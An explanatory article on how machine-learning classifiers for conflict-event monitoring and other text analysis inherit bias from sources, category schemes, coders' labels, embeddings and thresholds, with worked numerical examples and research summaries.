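# How machine-learning systems for information analysis inherit bias from their training data, and how to find and correct it

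## What inherited bias is, and how an analysis system is built

Inherited bias is a systematic skew in a machine-learning system's output that comes from the content or structure of its training data. Programmers supply the system with examples instead of writing rules for sorting text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until its output resembles the examples. If the examples lean one way, the output will probably lean the same way. Organisations meet this problem wherever they use such systems to sort, score or count more text than their staff could read, such as news reports, social media posts or case files.

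A group that monitors political violence might gather thousands of news reports every day and use a model to sort them into six categories: battles, explosions, violence against civilians, protests, riots, and "strategic developments" such as agreements and arrests. A model that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories is called a classifier. Each month the group would publish the totals for every country, and aid agencies would use them to plan their work.

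The six categories come from ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project. ACLED still has people sort the events, and describes its dataset, which grows by more than 375,000 events a year, as the work of researchers. Other producers use software. GDELT Cloud, an online news-data service, automatically generates records of violence and protest modelled on ACLED's. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave general-purpose language models events from Nigeria and Cameroon, and the models leaned towards classifying battles as violence against civilians. If a producer used a model like that, its published totals would count some fighting between armed groups as attacks on civilians.

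The way to correct a bias depends on where it entered the system. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has built a system that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings people gave to earlier candidates, and it underrates women. He also collects more records of women, but the system doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same source and have the same bias.

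### The stages of a system

POLECAT, a worldwide dataset of political events, is a useful example because its makers have been frank about its weaknesses. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) describes how they built it for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds.

The first decision is which texts to read. According to the *POLECAT Documentation*, the system takes in news in seven languages from over a thousand sources. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, an older record of armed conflict, uses a narrower set. *Deep Active Learning for Data Mining from Conflict Text Corpora* (Croicu, 2024) lists five global outlets (Reuters, Agence France-Presse, Associated Press, Xinhua and the BBC), which the programme searches with a fixed string of terms and supplements with reports from local organisations. The choice of sources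 introduces coverage bias, because a killing that none of them reported cannot appear in any count. POLECAT also filters out financial news, round-ups of several stories and reports mainly about crime, so it may miss a political murder that a newspaper treated as ordinary crime.

Next the builders choose the category scheme, which is the list of categories and record fields that every item must fit. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four schemes in use and shows that they differ even on what counts as a protest. A labour strike is a protest in one of them and a subclass of protest in another, while ACLED's scheme excludes it. Halterman and Keith do not think any of the four is more accurate than the others; each suits a different purpose. Whichever scheme is chosen, it skews the data, because events without a category of their own are either left out or counted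 in a neighbouring category, which inflates it.

Then people, called coders, read a sample of the texts and label each with the category they think it belongs to. A text together with its label is a training item. POLECAT needed 250 to 500 training items per category, according to slides by Schrodt. Even that modest number takes a lot of work to collect when a category is rare. In one set that Croicu used, 4,017 of 187,577 events concerned election violence, so a coder drawing events at random would go through about 47 to find one. Label bias comes from the coders' habits. If they all accept the army's account of who was a fighter, the labels will reflect that account.

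Most builders start with a model that has already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Halterman and colleagues chose DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of a model called BERT. BERT was trained to guess masked words in 3.4 billion words of text from English Wikipedia and free novels by unpublished authors. In learning to do this, a model forms embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Because the embedding of a phrase also reflects the text around it, the model can distinguish a column of tanks that "rolled into" a town from an aid convoy that did the same, which older systems built on lists of phrases could not do. But embeddings also pick up stereotypes from the training text. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias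 in Machine Learning*, point to embeddings learned from Google News in which "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

The pretrained model knows a good deal about English and nothing about the group's six categories. Fine-tuning, further training on the smaller set of labelled items, supplies that. Three terms belong to this step:

- **Features** are the properties of an item that the model can use, such as its words, their order and the numbers in their embeddings.
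- **Parameters** are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, such as the weight given to the word "soldiers".
- The **loss** is a single number for how far the model's outputs lie from the labels.

Hellström and colleagues give the most common form of the loss as

L = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for the features of training item i and yᵢ for its label, say 1 for an attack on civilians and 0 for anything else. The model's output for that item is f(xᵢ). Training adjusts the parameters to make L small. The formula doesn't include what actually happened in the village that day, so if the coders made consistent errors, training treats those errors as correct answers.

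Fine-tuning can add a skew if the mix of training examples differs from the mix in real data. Halterman and colleagues trained each of POLECAT's event classifiers on equal numbers of texts inside and outside its category, although no category makes up half the news. A model trained this way may assign the category too often. They were unsure whether this mattered, but they did find that their system marked too many texts, so they reported only cases with scores above the 90th percentile.

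Many analysts now skip both the labelling and the fine-tuning. They give a generative language model a text and a description of the category, and ask whether the text fits. Halterman and Keith worry that this also removes the questions human coders would raise. A coder who is unsure about a case asks whether strikes count, or how many people make a protest, and the analyst has to decide. A language model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label anyway, based on whatever meaning of the word it learned in training. Labelling costs less, but the result depends more on pretraining data that the analyst did not choose.

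Next, the builders test the classifier on labelled texts it has not seen and calculate two error rates. The miss rate is the share of true cases of a category that the classifier fails to mark. The false alarm rate is the share of other items that it wrongly marks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test reports describe attacks on civilians, and the classifier marks 80 of these and 45 of the other 900. Its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Neither rate is very useful if the same coders labelled the training and test texts, because their habits shape both sets of labels. A model that passes is, as Hellström and colleagues put it, no more and no less biased than the decisions it learned from. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, advise deciding how to measure performance before anyone builds the system,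 by asking what consequences each kind of error would have for the people who use it.

A system's counts can be too high. In the example just given, the classifier reports 125 attacks where there were 100, because a small false alarm rate applies to a large number of reports. Repetition also inflates counts. GDELT, a database that indexes news articles from around the world, creates several rows for one news event, one for each pair of actors and each event code. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) therefore warns that raw row counts greatly overstate the volume of coverage.

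The last stage is the analysts' use of the output. Muki and Owolabi point to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a system's output even where local reporting contradicts it. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, interviewed British officials and ran an exercise with them, and found them more willing to believe AI about which events had occurred than about why. Event counts are output of the first kind. If observers are sent according to the counts, next year's texts will come from the places that already had high counts, so skew at this stage can feed back into the source texts.

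### Three senses of "bias"

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of the word. "Bias" originally meant a slant, as in cloth cut on the diagonal, and came into English through the game of bowls, where a ball's uneven weight makes it curve. Its negative connotation in statistics may go back to Ronald Fisher, who used it for the difference between an estimate and the true value. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, observe that bias is always relative to something, even when that reference point is unstated. Stating the reference point separates three meanings that people tend to confuse when they argue about a biased system.

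In the statistical sense, data are biased when their errors tend to fall on one side of the true value, so the errors do not cancel out as the data grow. The 125 reported attacks are biased in this sense.

In a second sense, a system is biased if it falls short of a standard of fair treatment by serving one group of people worse than another without good reason. The third sense is partisan or institutional slant, where a system's words, categories or emphasis follow one party, government or organisation, compared with how others describe the same events. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service for language models, assesses these last two separately, as demographic fairness and ideological neutrality.

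A system can have any one of the three without the others. If the monitoring group's classifier overcounts protests by 25% in every region, regardless of who is marching, the totals are wrong, but no group fares worse than another and no party gains.

Suppose that two regions each suffer 100 attacks, but the classifier reports 80 in the first and 120 in the second because it is less accurate on the first region's dialect, not because of anyone's politics. The national total of 200 is correct, but aid allocated by the regional figures will give the first region less than its share.

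If the system also writes a one-line summary of each event, its output can be slanted even when it sorts every report correctly, for every region. It might call each uprising "unrest" because the interior ministry does. This slant comes from framing, the choice of words, actors and causes through which a source presents an event, and no error rate would reveal it.

Accuracy does not guarantee fairness either. In 2018, women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that figure. A search that did would be statistically accurate but could still reinforce a stereotype. Google has since changed its results to show more women.

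### Where the idea comes from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were the first to treat the subject explicitly, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes steady errors that harm no one unfairly, as well as isolated injustices. It corresponds to the second of the three senses and does not cover the surplus of protests described above.

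Their lasting contribution was to divide bias into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society, its institutions and practices, and exists before the system is built. In the monitoring system, it includes newspapers' preference for events in the capital. Technical bias comes from constraints and choices in how the system is built. POLECAT's coder, as its makers described it in 2023, read only the first 1,024 characters of a story because the underlying model accepts a limited length of text. It therefore could not record a death mentioned only later in the story. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the people or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. A classifier fine-tuned on reports of a rural insurgency may do badly after a coup, when most of the violence consists of soldiers firing on crowds in cities.

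Inherited bias includes most pre-existing bias and the technical bias that comes from choices about the training data, such as the category scheme or the mix of items. It excludes the 1,024-character limit, which would distort a model's output even if the training data were perfect. Hellström and colleagues use "inherited bias" more narrowly, to mean that one tool's skewed output becomes the input from which another system learns. The broader definition used here includes that case, which is common now that so many classifiers start from someone else's pretrained model.

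Inherited bias also differs from data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training items to change what a model does. Inherited bias can arise without any wrongdoing, as it did when reporters went where they could and coders followed their instructions. An investigator who suspects poisoning looks for the items that someone tampered with, but an inherited skew may run through thousands of ordinary items. War propaganda is a borderline case. ACLED's *FAQs* (2023) note that parties to a conflict have reason to exaggerate their own successes and play down those of their opponents. They write such bulletins for human readers, but a model later trained on them inherits their slant.

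An analyst's own prejudice is also separate from the model's inherited bias. An analyst convinced that rebels commit most atrocities may accept a table that supports this view without checking it, and question one that doesn't. Retraining the model on other texts would change its inherited bias but not the analyst's conviction. When the model's bias matches the analyst's, the analyst is especially unlikely to notice the model's error.

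## How training turns patterns in data into parameters

Training fits a classifier to its labels. The monitoring group's classifier therefore learns how often coders mark a given kind of report as an attack on civilians, which may differ from how often such reports describe real attacks.

### What the loss rewards

Take 100 reports with identical features, so that the model must give all of them the same output f, and suppose that coders marked 30 of them as attacks. With the squared loss from the previous section, the total loss on these reports is

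L = 30(f − 1)² + 70f²

which is smallest at f = 0.3. If 40 of the reports really described attacks, an output of 0.4 would be correct, but it would raise the loss from 21 to 22, and training would push the output back down.

Most text classifiers use log loss, also known as cross-entropy. For each item, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item's label, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) defines as a loss that a predictor can minimise, on average, only by stating the exact probability of the event, in this case the label. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) places the minimum of log loss at the distribution that generated the labels, which in the monitoring group come from the coders.

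If the coders sometimes miss attacks but never raise a false alarm, then

g(x) = p(x) × c(x)

A report's features are written as x. The true rate p(x) is the share of reports with those features that describe attacks, c(x) is the chance that a coder records such an attack, and g(x) is the share of reports with those features that are labeled as attacks. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training brings the model's output close to g(x), but the analysts want p(x).

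In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues prove this formula for data in which people have labelled some true cases and left everything else unlabelled. One of their examples is computer security, where public blocklists tend to contain the widely known types of malicious data. Many earlier methods assumed that every true case had the same chance of being labelled. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker and Davis let that chance depend on the item's features and called it the propensity score.

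If coders also wrongly mark a share a of the reports that don't describe attacks, the formula becomes g = cp + a(1 − p). With either formula, nobody can determine the coders' bias from the labels alone. A recorded rate of 24% could mean that 40% of the reports describe attacks and coders caught 60% of them, or that 24% do and coders caught them all. To measure the bias, someone has to establish the correct labels for at least some of the reports by other means.

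Medicine offers a rare chance to do that on a large scale. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among those whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. For anaemia the figure was 62%. The chance of being recorded also varied with features that a model could use. When the researchers divided the people in the diabetic range into ten groups by their predicted chance of having a record, the recorded share rose from 20% in the lowest group to 98% in the highest.

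Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. When each model picked the tenth of people it scored highest, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood tests, depending on the condition. Part of this gap may come from the two training sets including different people. But when they kept the same people in the training set and only added the positive blood tests to the labels, the models trained on diagnoses alone still found 8% to 20% fewer. A missing diagnosis isn't always an error, since a doctor may decide that a borderline result doesn't need one, but the model learns from the record either way.

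Doctors recorded anaemia more often in the most deprived participants and in those who were not white, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. So c(x) is not always lowest for disadvantaged groups.

Labellers also miss more cases when cases are rare, and models learn to do the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. They missed more blasts when 20% of the gold-standard images contained one than when half did, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The models trained on their labels showed the same pattern.

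### An example with biased coders

Suppose the monitoring group has 2,000 reports of violence, 1,000 naming state forces and 1,000 naming rebels. In each set, 40% describe attacks on civilians. The coders tend to accept the army's account of who was a fighter, so they correctly label 90% of the rebels' attacks on civilians but only 60% of the state's.

| | State forces | Rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
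| True attacks on civilians | 400 | 400 |
| Attacks the coders recorded | 240 | 360 |
| Recorded rate | 24% | 36% |

The group trains a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability P. With the actor as the only feature, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + w × rebel

where "rebel" is 1 if the report names rebels and 0 if it names state forces. For state reports, the loss is smallest when P = 0.24, so b = ln(0.24/0.76) = −1.15. For rebel reports it is smallest when P = 0.36, and ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.58. The weight w is the difference, about 0.58. With correct labels both rates would be 40% and the weight would be zero. The coders' deference to the army has become a number inside the model, which will apply it to every report it reads from then on.

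The group then checks calibration, meaning whether the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in a set of test reports. If the same coders labelled the test set, they recorded attacks in about 24% of its state reports and 36% of its rebel reports. These rates match the model's outputs, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. But its outputs are 16 percentage points below the true rate for state forces and 4 points below it for rebels.

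A better model, one that correctly gave 40% for both actors, would fail this check because it would appear to exaggerate state attacks by 16 points. Routine recalibration would then lower its outputs to 24% and 36%. In experiments reported in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) found that recalibrating a model to annotators' labels can make it less accurate about the truth.

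They also show that a larger test set generally leaves the error in place, and that a majority vote among annotators may not remove it. In this example, if three coders with the same habits as before label every report independently, a majority of them will record 97% of the rebels' attacks and 65% of the state's. The recorded rates become 38.9% and 25.9%, which widens the gap from 12 points to 13.

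Hanada and Futami propose a way to estimate annotators' error rates from their disagreements and correct for them. They assume that, among reports with the same true label, an annotator's error rates do not depend on the model's score. That assumption fails here because these coders miss more attacks in state reports, and the model gives those reports lower scores.

Testing on flawed labels can also lead a builder to choose the wrong model. Jeong and colleagues compared four anaemia models, each trained on a different kind of label. The model trained on diagnoses doctors made in the following five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia. Later diagnoses worked better as a test for diabetes, which doctors record quickly and almost completely.

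### Why deleting the actor does not remove the bias

Hiding the actor from the model may not remove the bias, because other words in a report may reveal who was involved. Suppose "checkpoint" occurs in 80% of reports involving the state and 20% of those involving rebels. Suppose also that the word is unrelated to whether civilians were attacked and, once the actor is known, to whether the coders recorded an attack. The model's only input is now whether a report contains the word.

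Of the 1,000 reports that contain it, 800 name state forces and 200 name rebels. The coders recorded attacks in 24% of the first lot and 36% of the second, which makes 192 + 72 = 264, or 26.4%. Of the 1,000 reports without the word, they recorded 336, or 33.6%. The weight on "checkpoint" is therefore

ln(0.264/0.736) − ln(0.336/0.664) = −0.34

A word that carries no information about attacks now lowers a report's score because it is a proxy. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another because the two occur together.

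Deleting the actor narrows the gap in average output from 12 points to 4.3, with state reports now at 27.8% and rebel reports at 32.2%. But some of the error has moved to other reports. A rebel report that mentions a checkpoint used to score 36% and now scores 26.4%, further from the true 40%. The gap also widens again with more proxies, and a real report may contain dozens. If "barracks" is as strong a proxy as "checkpoint" and occurs independently of it among reports on the same actor, the gap grows to about 6.4 points.

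Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a general formula for this. In words, the bias a model inherits from its labels is

(difference in average label error between the groups) × (how far the features reveal the group)

They derive the product for an experiment that rewrites the same application as a man's or a woman's, but it also describes the checkpoint example. The first factor is the difference in the coders' average error, which is −16 points for state reports and −4 for rebel reports, a difference of 12. The second factor measures how well someone could guess the actor from the word alone. The probability they gave to "rebel" would average 0.68 for rebel reports and 0.32 for state reports, a difference of 0.36. Multiplying 12 by 0.36 gives the 4.3 points. Hiding the actor reduces only the second factor, and it removes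 the bias completely only if nothing else in the text reveals the actor.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested both factors in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). They used seven common datasets, five of them tables of personal or community records and two of them medical images, and never gave the model the sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, which is the same as lowering c(x) for that group, and left the test labels unchanged.

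In a dataset on personal income, the share of true high earners the model identified was initially 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Changing 20% of the women's positive labels widened the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55. The remaining features in this dataset predicted gender very well. In two other datasets, one on reoffending and one on employment, the remaining features predicted ethnicity poorly, and even changing every positive label in the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap. Because the model could not easily tell the groups apart, the changed labels lowered its scores for everyone, much as "checkpoint" lowered the scores of some rebel reports.

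### How embeddings spread a bias to new words

Current text classifiers seldom treat each word as a separate feature. They use embeddings, which reflect the words that tend to occur together. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) is the share of texts that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The PMI is zero if the words occur independently, positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

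Suppose that all 1,000 state reports contain the word "soldiers" and no rebel report does. "Checkpoint" also occurs in 1,000 of the 2,000 reports. The two words would appear together in 500 reports by chance, but they appear together in 800, so their PMI is ln(800/500) = 0.47. If "insurgents" occurs in every rebel report and nowhere else, it appears with "checkpoint" in only 200 reports, and their PMI is ln(200/500) = −0.92.

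In practice, programs count words that occur within a few places of each other across a very large body of text. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, the method behind the Google News embeddings, in effect compresses a table of PMI values. It adjusts each word's list of numbers so that multiplying it entry by entry with a neighbouring word's list, then summing the products, gives roughly the pair's PMI minus a constant. BERT and similar models have no such simple formula, but they too learn from which words occur in which contexts.

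This lets a coder's habit affect words that the coder never read. Suppose "barracks" never occurs in the group's labelled reports. In the pretraining text, "barracks" and "checkpoint" both often occurred near "soldiers", so they have similar embeddings. Fine-tuning lowers the score for "checkpoint" by changing the weights on the numbers in its embedding. Because "barracks" has similar numbers, a later report that mentions barracks will probably score lower too. For the same reason, deleting "checkpoint" from the text achieves little if words with similar embeddings remain.

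Isley and colleagues measured how much embeddings reveal about gender in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions staff's scores, from 4 to 20, as correct, then added a bias of known size by raising men's scores and lowering women's. They trained linear models on embeddings of the CVs, essays, references and transcripts, without a gender field. A separate model predicted gender from the same embeddings. Given a random man and a random woman, it ranked the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time.

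The admissions models therefore inherited most of the added bias. When that bias raised men's scores by an average of 2.5 points and lowered women's by the same amount, the top fifth of applicants contained almost no women. Even when the researchers removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender before computing the embeddings, the model that predicted gender ranked a man and a woman correctly 81.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

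A weight on a proxy doesn't prove that the labels were biased, because the model may simply lack a feature it needs. Even with no bias added, the admissions models favoured applications rewritten as women's by 0.64 points, with a margin of 0.56. Isley and colleagues doubt that the staff's scores caused this, since they found no significant gender gap in those scores after adjusting for the qualities the staff were looking for. They suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a stand-in for them. They say the same thing may explain why Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down CVs containing "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring records.

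### When the output is more skewed than the labels

In the examples so far, the model has at worst reproduced the coders' skew. A system can also enlarge it, which is called amplification. This often happens when the system converts a probability into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose coders recorded attacks in 55% of rebel reports and 45% of state reports, and the model's only input is the actor. It outputs 0.55 for rebel reports and 0.45 for state reports. If the system marks every report that scores above 0.5 as an attack, it marks all of the rebel reports and none of the state reports, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

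The training worked correctly, because this rule makes the fewest errors against the labels when the actor is the only information available. If the group had averaged the probabilities instead of counting the marks, it would have recovered the recorded 55% and 45%. Real reports contain much more than the actor's name, and the more clearly their other features indicate an attack, the less the threshold amplifies the difference.

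Balancing the classes can have the same effect. In the original example, with recorded rates of 36% and 24%, a threshold of 0.5 would mark no reports. Builders often give a rare category's items more weight in the loss, or train on equal numbers of items inside and outside the category, as POLECAT's makers did. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows that log loss with unequal class weights is no longer strictly proper, so the outputs stop being probabilities of the label. If the group weights its 600 recorded attacks to count as much as the 1,400 other reports, the outputs rise to 57% for rebels and 42% for state forces. The system now marks every rebel report and no state report. The weight on "rebel" is still 0.58, and only the constant b has changed.

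Bias amplification attracted attention after a 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues of models that describe pictures. The person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man in the training pictures, and five times as likely in the model's predictions. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) identifies two causes of amplification in classifiers with two categories. It measures amplification as the share of items the model puts in a category minus the share that belong there.

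The first cause is an uneven mix of categories combined with uninformative features. Suppose 75% of items belong to category A, and the average items of the two categories lie only half a standard deviation apart. By the paper's formula, the most accurate classifier possible with those features will put about 99% of items in category A, so any correction reduces accuracy. The effect disappears when the categories are equally common.

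The second cause is a flaw in training, so builders can reduce it. Many features are weak, meaning that each is only slight evidence for one category. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent gives weak features too much weight when there is too little data. If most of these features favour the same category, the errors add up and the model overpredicts that category, even when both categories are equally common. In their simulations, the overprediction grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data.

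They then removed weak features from trained models. In a prostate dataset, this cut the excess from 47 points to 10 and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. In a colon dataset, the excess barely changed from 23 points. In the one text dataset they tried, the excess was only 1.6 points to begin with, although a vocabulary of thousands of words might seem especially prone to this problem.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) asked when a model exaggerates differences between groups. They sorted standard sets of small images into two categories, then inverted some of the images to create two artificial groups, which let them control how closely group and category were linked. In an intermediate range, the models' predictions consistently differed more between the groups than the labels did. The models could not amplify the difference at either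 extreme, because with no link there was no difference to amplify, and when group completely determined category the difference was already as large as it could be.

As the researchers increased a model's capacity by adding layers, widening them or loosening the limits on its weights, bias amplification first fell and then rose. They suspect that small models rely on the group because it is easy to recognise, while large ones can learn both signals and use the group to become more confident. The setting with the best accuracy did not have the least amplification, so a builder who tunes for accuracy alone may get more amplification than necessary.

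Hall and colleagues tested how much the ease of recognising the group matters by blending two pictures, one showing the category and the other showing the group. When the group picture was faint, the models dampened the bias. As the group picture became more visible than the category picture, they began to amplify the bias. If this carries over to text, models that classify conflict reports are likely to amplify bias, because the actor's name is often in the headline, while the evidence that the victims were civilians may be a few words near the end.

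Later work has given this a mathematical basis, although for a simplified kind of neural network. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in test error between two groups when they share one model with the gap when each has its own. It shows that the shared model can have the larger gap even when the groups are the same size and no misleading correlation links group and label. The risk is greatest when the model has more parameters than training items and the number of features is close to the number of items. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights can reduce this risk.

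A shared model can also help. In one experiment, the researchers randomly flipped 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% of those on green digits. Separate models for each color did much worse on green than on red, but a single model did about equally well on both because it learned the shapes from the cleaner red labels. This depended on the errors running in both directions. The coders who overlook state attacks err in only one direction, so a model that can identify the actor would still learn their error, however much clean rebel data it was trained on.

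A report that a model "amplifies bias" means little without the measure used. When recorded rates of 55% and 45% become predicted rates of 100% and 0%, the gap between the groups grows tenfold, which is amplification in the sense that Hall and colleagues use. There is no amplification on the measure used by Leino and colleagues, because the system marks half of all reports as attacks, the same share the coders recorded. No measure of this kind would detect the original problem, since a model that returns 36% and 24% amplifies nothing but still undercounts the army's attacks.

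*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated scoring of pupils who are still learning English, breaks the growth in a group gap down into errors that a builder can count. Applied to the monitoring group, with each error counted as a share of all reports on that actor, it is

(false alarms on rebels − false alarms on state forces) + (misses on state forces − misses on rebels)

In the threshold example, the system wrongly marks 45% of rebel reports and wrongly leaves 45% of state reports unmarked, judged by the coders' labels. These two error rates add up to 90 points, which is the full increase from 10 to 100.

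*BRIDGE the Gap* attributes this pattern to underrepresentation. The usual loss adds up errors over all items, so a small group has little influence on the parameters. Group size appeared to matter much less in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. When they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether, the gap in cases found grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons. The two findings may be compatible. If the same features indicate the same category in both groups, a model can learn them from either, and this seems to have been true of most of the datasets Ceccon and colleagues used. But pupils learning English may express a correct answer in words that other pupils rarely use, and then a model needs examples of their writing. Adding reports from a neglected region should likewise help most where local reporters describe attacks in their own terms, provided the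 coders label those reports correctly.

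## Checking which sources the texts came from

Better labels cannot cure coverage bias. Let r be the chance that an attack appears in at least one of the monitoring group's sources, and c, as before, the chance that a coder records a reported attack. On average,

recorded attacks = true attacks × r × c

Relabelling can only raise c. To learn about r, the group has to look at where its texts came from. It can list its sources and the share of texts each one supplies, compare their coverage with someone else's record, measure how much of the text repeats known outlets, and ask who was unable to publish.

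In *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, Demarest and Langer (2019) offer a checklist for this work called the Total Event Error framework, adapted from survey research. Representation errors affect which events are in a dataset, as when a conservative newspaper ignores violent demonstrations to avoid encouraging imitators. Measurement errors affect the details recorded about an event, as when a paper prints the police's estimate of a crowd but not the organisers'. Both kinds of error can be systematic (bias) or random (unreliability).

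Demarest and Langer look for both errors at every step: choosing news sources, choosing which of their reports to read, writing the coding rules, coding, comparing the result with non-media records, and adjusting the data. They include adjustment because a correction can make the data less accurate. Under ACLED's 2017 rules, for instance, coders had to enter 12 when a report put the number of dead at "dozens".

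### Listing the sources and their shares

The list needs one row per report, giving the outlet, its language and home country, the date, the event and whoever the report quotes. Many conflict datasets keep only one row per event. Cook and Weidmann, in *Lost in Aggregation*, object that this discards the differences between reports, which are useful for finding errors. Suppose one report of a clash gives 10 deaths and another gives 50. The Social Conflict Analysis Database would enter the mean, 30, and ACLED the lower figure, 10. Someone who sees only the merged rows cannot tell that the sources disagreed, or which of them always gives the higher number.

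The group should calculate each source's share of events as well as its share of texts. If forty websites reprint an agency story, the reprints count as forty training texts but only one event, and a model trained on all of them is trained on that agency's wording forty times.

Different types of sources can report similar shares of rural events and still all miss many of them. ACLED checked its African records for urban bias by counting how many events took place outside towns of at least 100,000 people. The share was 56% for international sources, 58% for national ones and 62% for local ones. ACLED suggests that the figures may be so close because international outlets take their information from national ones, which take theirs from local ones. The check included only events with an exact location. Reports from remote areas often name only a district or province, so the check probably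 left out many remote events. Since nobody knows what share of all events happened outside these towns, even 62% could be far too low.

Each source also needs a start date and an end date. If the group adds twenty local radio stations in March, recorded attacks will rise that month even if violence doesn't. Keeping the list of sources fixed avoids this, but Miller, Kishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* that a fixed list misses violence that only newer sources report. They help to run ACLED and the Global Terrorism Database, and have themselves had to choose between keeping a fixed list and adding new sources.

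### Comparing coverage with an independent record

To see what the news left out, the group needs a record that doesn't depend on the same news. Such records are rare. Demarest and Langer collected results from the comparisons that researchers have managed to make, among them these:

| News source | Compared with | What the news source captured |
|---|---|---|
| International news | US military records, Afghanistan | 28.5% of lethal events |
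| International news | National news | 1.5–5% of protests and riots, about 25% of lethal events |
| National news | Police records | 20–60% of protests |
| Guatemalan newspapers | Human rights groups' records | About a tenth of the lethal violence |
| Guatemalan newspapers | Interviews | About half of the lethal violence |

The Guatemalan rows show how little of a state's repression newspapers may report. They come from Christian Davenport and Patrick Ball, who compared records of state violence between 1977 and 1995. The newspapers concentrated on cities, where their reporters could work, and faced censorship. Human rights groups recorded far more killings but favoured large ones, and the interviews mostly described violence in rural areas. A classifier trained on the newspapers would have had few examples of army violence in the countryside.

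The Afghan comparison began as a question about whether mobile phones increase violence. In 2013 Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found more recorded violence in African areas with phone coverage, and argued that phones help armed groups organise. But phones also help witnesses reach reporters, which could make violence there more likely to be recorded. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this second explanation with a military dataset that contains almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. He checked which attacks had appeared in international news, and found that news outlets were more likely to report those in areas with phone coverage. Phones had a positive estimated effect on violence when he used only the attacks in the news, but the effect disappeared when he used the military data.

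An invented example shows how this happens. Two districts each suffer 100 attacks a year, and only one has phone coverage.

| | Phone coverage | No coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Small attacks | 80 | 80 |
| Small attacks in the news | 41 | 12 |
| Large attacks | 20 | 20 |
| Large attacks in the news | 19 | 18 |
| All attacks in the news | 60 | 30 |

A model that predicts the logarithm of the number of attacks will give phone coverage a weight of ln(60/30) = 0.69, although its true effect is zero. The weight is ln(41/12) = 1.23 for small attacks alone and ln(19/18) = 0.05 for large ones.

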